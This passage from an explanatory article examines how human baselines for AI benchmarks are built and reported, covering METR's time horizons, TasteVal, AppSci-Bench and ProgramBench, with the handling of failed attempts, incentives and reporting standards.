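These professionals had never seen the code before. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and compared the people who maintain it with outside contractors. Maintainers graded the results as they would a pull request, where 1 means ready to merge, 0.75 means mergeable with small flaws, and 0.25 means that it needs changes first. Four of the resulting tasks have times for both groups:

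| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that the researchers had split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

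The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. The smallest ratio comes from the statistical task, where the contractor's work wasn't ready to merge, so the real difference there was probably larger. Four tasks are far too few for a reliable average, but the gap is so wide that benchmark designers have to specify which kind of person they timed.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Three models made about 30 attempts to add the comments and never completed the task, which was five minutes of work for the maintainers and an hour and a half for the contractor. The contractor's time makes the failures less surprising, because the best of the three models had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

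An agent starting on an unfamiliar repository is in much the same position as a new contractor, so a contractor's time seems a fairer comparison of ability than a maintainer's. But a company that wants to know whether an agent would save its maintainers work needs the maintainers' time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Skill also makes a difference among outsiders. In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its contractors.

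### Time limits, pay and help

On HCAST, the researchers measured how long people took to reach a target score. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, each expert instead had eight hours to get the best score possible, for example by making a training script run faster, and the researchers measured that score. For their time-horizon analysis, Kwa and colleagues counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours.

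A fixed time limit suits tasks with no natural end, like the speed-ups discussed earlier, and it lets researchers give people and agents the same amount of time. But it changes what "eight-hour task" means. On HCAST, it means a task that took about eight hours for the people who finished it. On RE-Bench, experts worked on the task for eight hours, and roughly half of them would normally miss the bar because it is their own average.

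The winner can also depend on the time limit. Suppose an agent scores 60 points within an hour and then stops improving, while an expert has 20 points after an hour and 70 after eight. The agent might win with a two-hour limit, but the expert wins with an eight-hour one. Recording scores throughout the attempt avoids having to choose one limit. Equal time also doesn't mean equal effort, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Researchers could instead give agents and people equal budgets of money or computing power, and each choice would produce a different comparison.

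METR paid HCAST participants a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than others. These bonuses can make it sensible to give up on a hard task. To use invented figures, suppose a success pays $150 and a contractor is stuck on a task with a 20% chance of finishing in another four hours. Carrying on is worth about $7.50 an hour in expected bonuses, while a new task with an 80% chance of success in one hour is worth $120 an hour. Kwa and colleagues say their scheme did encourage people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

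The researchers watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. A ten-minute task might therefore involve only a few minutes of programming. For tasks lasting a few seconds, METR built a separate web page because the usual setup would have added more time than the task itself took.

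Whether people may use AI matters more every year. HCAST participants could not use certain AI tools, and METR discarded attempts that broke the rule. RE-Bench participants could use AI, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), people had to build AI agents for business processes and could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models plan machine-learning experiments. The experts had to plan and interpret the experiments without AI, but a model wrote all the code for both groups.

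| | HCAST | RE-Bench | *AppSci-Bench* | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Contractors with relevant experience | The same pool | Two per task, not its authors | 24 researchers with experience related to their task |
| Limit | Paid for up to 8 hours | 8 hours | About 4 hours, not strictly enforced | 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in all |
| AI help | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed | For writing code only |
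| Human result | Average time of successes | Average score | Each attempt on its own | Best score on each task |

When people can use the same model as the agent, the comparison measures what a person adds to the model rather than human ability alone. On *AppSci-Bench*, both people and the agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The better of two human attempts beat the average of three successful agent attempts on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

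Comparing the better of two human attempts with the average of three agent runs favors people. If human and agent scores followed the same bell curve, the better human attempt would beat the agent's average about 71% of the time. A human win on most tasks is therefore roughly what one would expect even if people were no better than the agent. However, the agent's average leaves out its failed builds, which makes the agent look better.

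Test feedback can change the result as much as an assistant does. If someone has a 40% chance of getting a task right with one submission, three independent submissions raise the chance to 78%, and error messages from the hidden tests could raise it further. A person who sees those messages shouldn't be compared with an agent that doesn't. In *TasteVal*, both people and models could see their scores on a validation set while they worked, but not on the final test set.

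Repeated attempts are harder to match between people and models. METR usually runs a model six to eight times on each task, starting afresh each time. A person who tries again remembers the first attempt, so a human success rate has to come from several people. Unlike a model's success rate, which reflects only variation between runs, it then reflects differences in skill as well as luck.

The definition of success needs the same care. If the grader also requires a precise output format, people who stop when their code works may fail because of something they would have fixed in a minute. If reviewers judge the work, the results also depend on who the reviewers are. On METR's internal issues, scores from different maintainers had correlations of 88% to 91%, but the correlations for contractors' scores were only 50% to 60%.

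### What to do with failed attempts

Suppose three engineers try the same task. One finishes in one hour, one finishes in two, and the third gives up after eight. METR's method ignores the failure and takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

√(1 × 2) ≈ 1.4 hours

If the third engineer would have finished eventually, the time would have been more than eight hours. Using eight as the lowest possible value gives

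∛(1 × 2 × 8) ≈ 2.5 hours.

The task's length is therefore at least 2.5 hours for this group, not 1.4. If a model completes half of such tasks, leaving out the human failures makes its time horizon look shorter than it is. The bias is probably worst for long tasks, on which METR's participants often succeeded less than half the time.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They left out failures partly because they couldn't afford enough attempts to estimate how the chance of success grows with time. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. If the third engineer in the example had stopped because of a phone call, the eight hours would be weak evidence of the task's difficulty.

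Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died, offers a compromise. It treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes that person longer than eight hours, without guessing how much longer. METR expects this would increase its task lengths. The usual methods assume that the people who stop are otherwise like those who continue. METR's pay scheme makes this doubtful, because people who found a task hard had the most reason to leave it early. An attempt abandoned after 20 minutes also adds very little information, because it shows only that the task takes that person more than 20 minutes.

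The median is less sensitive to failures. In the example, it is two hours whether the third engineer would have needed nine hours or ninety. But the median can be calculated only if more than half of the people finish, so it can't be used on the longest tasks, where correcting for failures matters most.

The choice of average also affects the human time reported for a task. Times of one hour and four hours have an arithmetic mean of 2.5 hours and a geometric mean of 2 hours. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less, and because Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' success better. METR estimates that the arithmetic mean would make its average times about 25% longer.

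Individual times are also very noisy. In an analysis from March 2026, METR compared successful attempts at the same task and estimated that 80% of them fall within a factor of about three of the task's typical time. If only one person finished a task that typically takes two hours, the recorded time could be 40 minutes or six hours. By the same estimate, averaging four successes would narrow the factor to about 1.6. Where METR has no successful attempt, it uses a researcher's estimate. These estimates are only slightly less accurate than a single timed success, with 80% falling within a factor of four of the typical time.

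This noise can bias the results in the opposite direction from missing failures. Some of the longest recorded times are too long because somebody was unusually slow or a researcher guessed too high, so a model that completes those tasks gets too much credit. METR tentatively estimates that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% time horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Nobody has shown which of the two biases is larger.

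Comparing people with models by success rate may understate people's ability. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their participants in the same way as for the models. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid participants for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because participants had an incentive to give up.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using these imperfect rates anyway. METR measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a fixed 50%. The post instead uses the length at which it falls to the human success rate, since people also fail long tasks more often. For Claude Opus 4.5, the fitted curves for the model and for people meet at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The author warned readers not to take this number literally, and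 explained in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* how much it depends on the participants. If properly motivated people did twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the curves would meet at 35.9 minutes.

So the same model could roughly match people on tasks of any length or fall behind them after half an hour. We can't tell from METR's data which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how well METR's participants would have done with better incentives. The author reasonably concluded that the comparison needs better human baselines.

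### Taking the best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing the training data for a small language model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the benchmark uses the best attempt instead of averaging over the people who succeeded. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford.

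The experts got more help with preparation than people in most studies. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. This partly offsets the advantage a model gets from being trained on much of the literature. It also reduces the risk that an expert loses simply because they haven't worked on that exact subject lately.

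The researchers wanted to measure how well people and models choose experiments, not how well they program. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. People and models alike had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

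The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn report a multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. This corresponds to matching the best expert in about 17 hours of computing instead of 40.

Using the best human attempt as the baseline sets a high standard, which rises with the number of people who attempt the task. The best of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts. The best of three is at the 75th percentile and the best of ten at the 91st. Beating the expert baseline is therefore a stronger result on a task that four people attempted than on one that two attempted. Some of the best attempts will also have been lucky, since even equally skilled experts get different scores.

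Claude Opus 5.5's result is an average over six runs per task, so a model exactly as good as the experts would usually score below the baseline, which makes its lead more impressive. However, the range from 1.15 to 4.37 reflects only the choice of tasks and the variation between the model's runs. It doesn't include the uncertainty from using about three experts per task, and a different group could have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline.

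Having a model write the code might also have held the experts back, because researchers often learn from writing and debugging an experiment themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this for a model by letting Claude Opus 4.8 do the experts' job as well as the coding, and its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 compared with 0.84). That can't show whether people would do better writing their own code, and finding out would take a second group of experts. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. A run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the money for one expert attempt would have paid for about 32 model runs.

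Readers need the best expert's score to judge whether a model could replace the strongest member of a research team, and the whole range of human scores to judge whether it would do better than the next person they hire. Publishing every attempt gives them both, and lets them see whether one outstanding person set the top score or several people came close to it.

### Tasks too long for people to attempt

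As models improve, benchmark makers need longer tasks, which cost more to have people attempt. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The suite also contains five RE-Bench tasks, which may be the same five. If so, their eight hours are a limit the researchers set, and METR has not measured how long anyone needs to finish a task in this range.

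At the hourly rate in *TasteVal*, having five people spend eight hours on each of the 31 tasks would cost almost $150,000. If half of the attempts failed, most tasks would have two or three completion times, and some would probably have none. Tasks of 20 or 30 hours would cost even more, and few professionals can fit them in alongside a job.

ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, came out without human scores. One reader objected that a model's score of zero means little if people would also score zero. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the original program. They also found five tasks whose output might depend on implementation details, but none of the tests for those tasks checked such details. This supports the claim that the tests are fair in principle, but it doesn't show how much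 of a program a skilled engineer could reproduce in a week.

The reference implementation can't replace a measurement of people on the same task, because the people who wrote it never had to match somebody else's program, and a project like FFmpeg took many people years to write.

The closest evidence comes from MirrorCode, the similar benchmark mentioned earlier. An engineer who attempted several of its tasks found it very hard to match a program byte for byte. The engineer used a tool that generates many inputs to find cases where the copy and the original differed. Some differences came from bugs in the original, which the copy had to reproduce even where this ruined a clean design. Others came from how different systems handle decimal numbers or language settings. The engineer doesn't remember ever getting full marks.

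This is one person's recollection, not a measured baseline. But when each task has hundreds of tests, as in ProgramBench, even a nearly perfect copy can easily fail at least one. If a study reported only complete solutions, the person who wrote that copy would count as a failure, just like someone who never got the program to start. Also reporting the share of tests passed and how long each person worked would be more informative.

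Human failure also doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Someone involved in MirrorCode says AI can solve most of its tasks, even though the engineer never fully solved one. If five people fail a task, the true human success rate could still be as high as 45%, according to the formula used earlier for blind re-implementations.

A single success is much more informative about whether a task is possible. Kwa and colleagues report that people completed every task in METR's original suite at least once. Many of these attempts were by METR's own staff or under different conditions, so the researchers left them out of the timed baselines. This was sensible, because a benchmark maker can give people extra time, hints or test results to show that a task is possible, but a comparison between people and agents requires the same conditions for both.

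When people fail a task, giving them more help can show why. Suppose an engineer fails after eight hours, then sees which test failed and fixes the problem in five minutes. Either the engineer missed a requirement or the instruction left it out, and reading the instruction can show which. If the engineer still fails after another week with the test results and advice from a maintainer, the task is either extremely hard or broken, and a second engineer should probably examine the grader before anyone pays for more attempts.

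Benchmark makers sometimes remove the tasks that people fail. METR wrote 71 tasks for its shortest set, then dropped those that more than one participant had failed, which left 66. This removes many faulty tasks, but it also raises the measured human success rate, which was 95% on the remaining tasks (236 of 249 attempts). Similarly, selecting tasks because current models fail them makes the models look worse compared with people.

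In the discussion of ProgramBench, one commenter proposed letting people use the latest AI models. People could then attempt tasks that would otherwise take them weeks, and a success would prove that the task is possible. If agents failed the same task on their own, the success would also suggest that human guidance still makes a difference. But it wouldn't show what people can do without AI, and it might depend on a model that didn't exist a few months earlier. If the model does nearly all the work, the result is hardly a human baseline. The recordings that METR uses to detect cheating could show how much the person and the model each contributed.

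Some tasks will be too long for people to finish, even with AI. Researchers could then split a task into stages, time people on a few of them, and compare these times with an expert's estimates. The total would still be uncertain, because early decisions that turn out to be wrong often make later work on a long project harder, and timing stages separately doesn't capture that added difficulty.

### What a baseline report should disclose

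In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a position paper calling for more rigour and transparency in human baselines. As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* summarises it, reviews of existing baselines had found small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and no account of uncertainty. The remedies are to recruit enough people of the kind the claim is about, give people and models the same tasks, and report how much chance could have changed the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, draws on Wei and colleagues for a further demand that papers make clear when they lack a human baseline they should have.

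People and models should be given the same version of each task. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from models on four tasks, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. The experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. The researchers point out this difference, which readers could not have learned from the figures alone, and treat the lower multipliers as a minimum for how the models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

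*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Reports must also describe the testing conditions, the human results and any differences between the human and AI tests. A report without a human baseline has to explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and give another point of comparison, such as expert judgments or the scores of earlier models.

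For coding tasks, the choices in this section suggest a few additions:

- **People:** their experience with the programming language and the project, and whether any of them wrote the tasks or had seen the reference solution.
- **Conditions:** the time limit, pay and bonuses, the name and version of any AI assistant, the number of submissions, and what people saw of the test results.
- **Attempts:** every attempt, including failures and discarded ones, with the time spent and the reason it ended.
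- **Scoring:** what counted as success, how the researchers combined the attempts, and which tasks have measured times and which have estimates.

An invented entry for one task might read, "Ten professional Python developers who had never worked on this project each had up to eight hours, without AI or access to the hidden tests. Each earned $100 an hour whether or not they succeeded, and could submit once. Six passed, in a geometric mean of 2.9 hours. Three worked for the full eight hours without passing, and one stopped after 40 minutes because of illness."

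With six successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%, so even this fairly expensive baseline couldn't show whether a model that passes half the time is better or worse than these developers. The entry does let readers decide how to treat the failures. For example, they could leave out the developer who fell ill and count the other three as needing more than eight hours, which would raise the task's typical time from 2.9 hours to at least 4.1.
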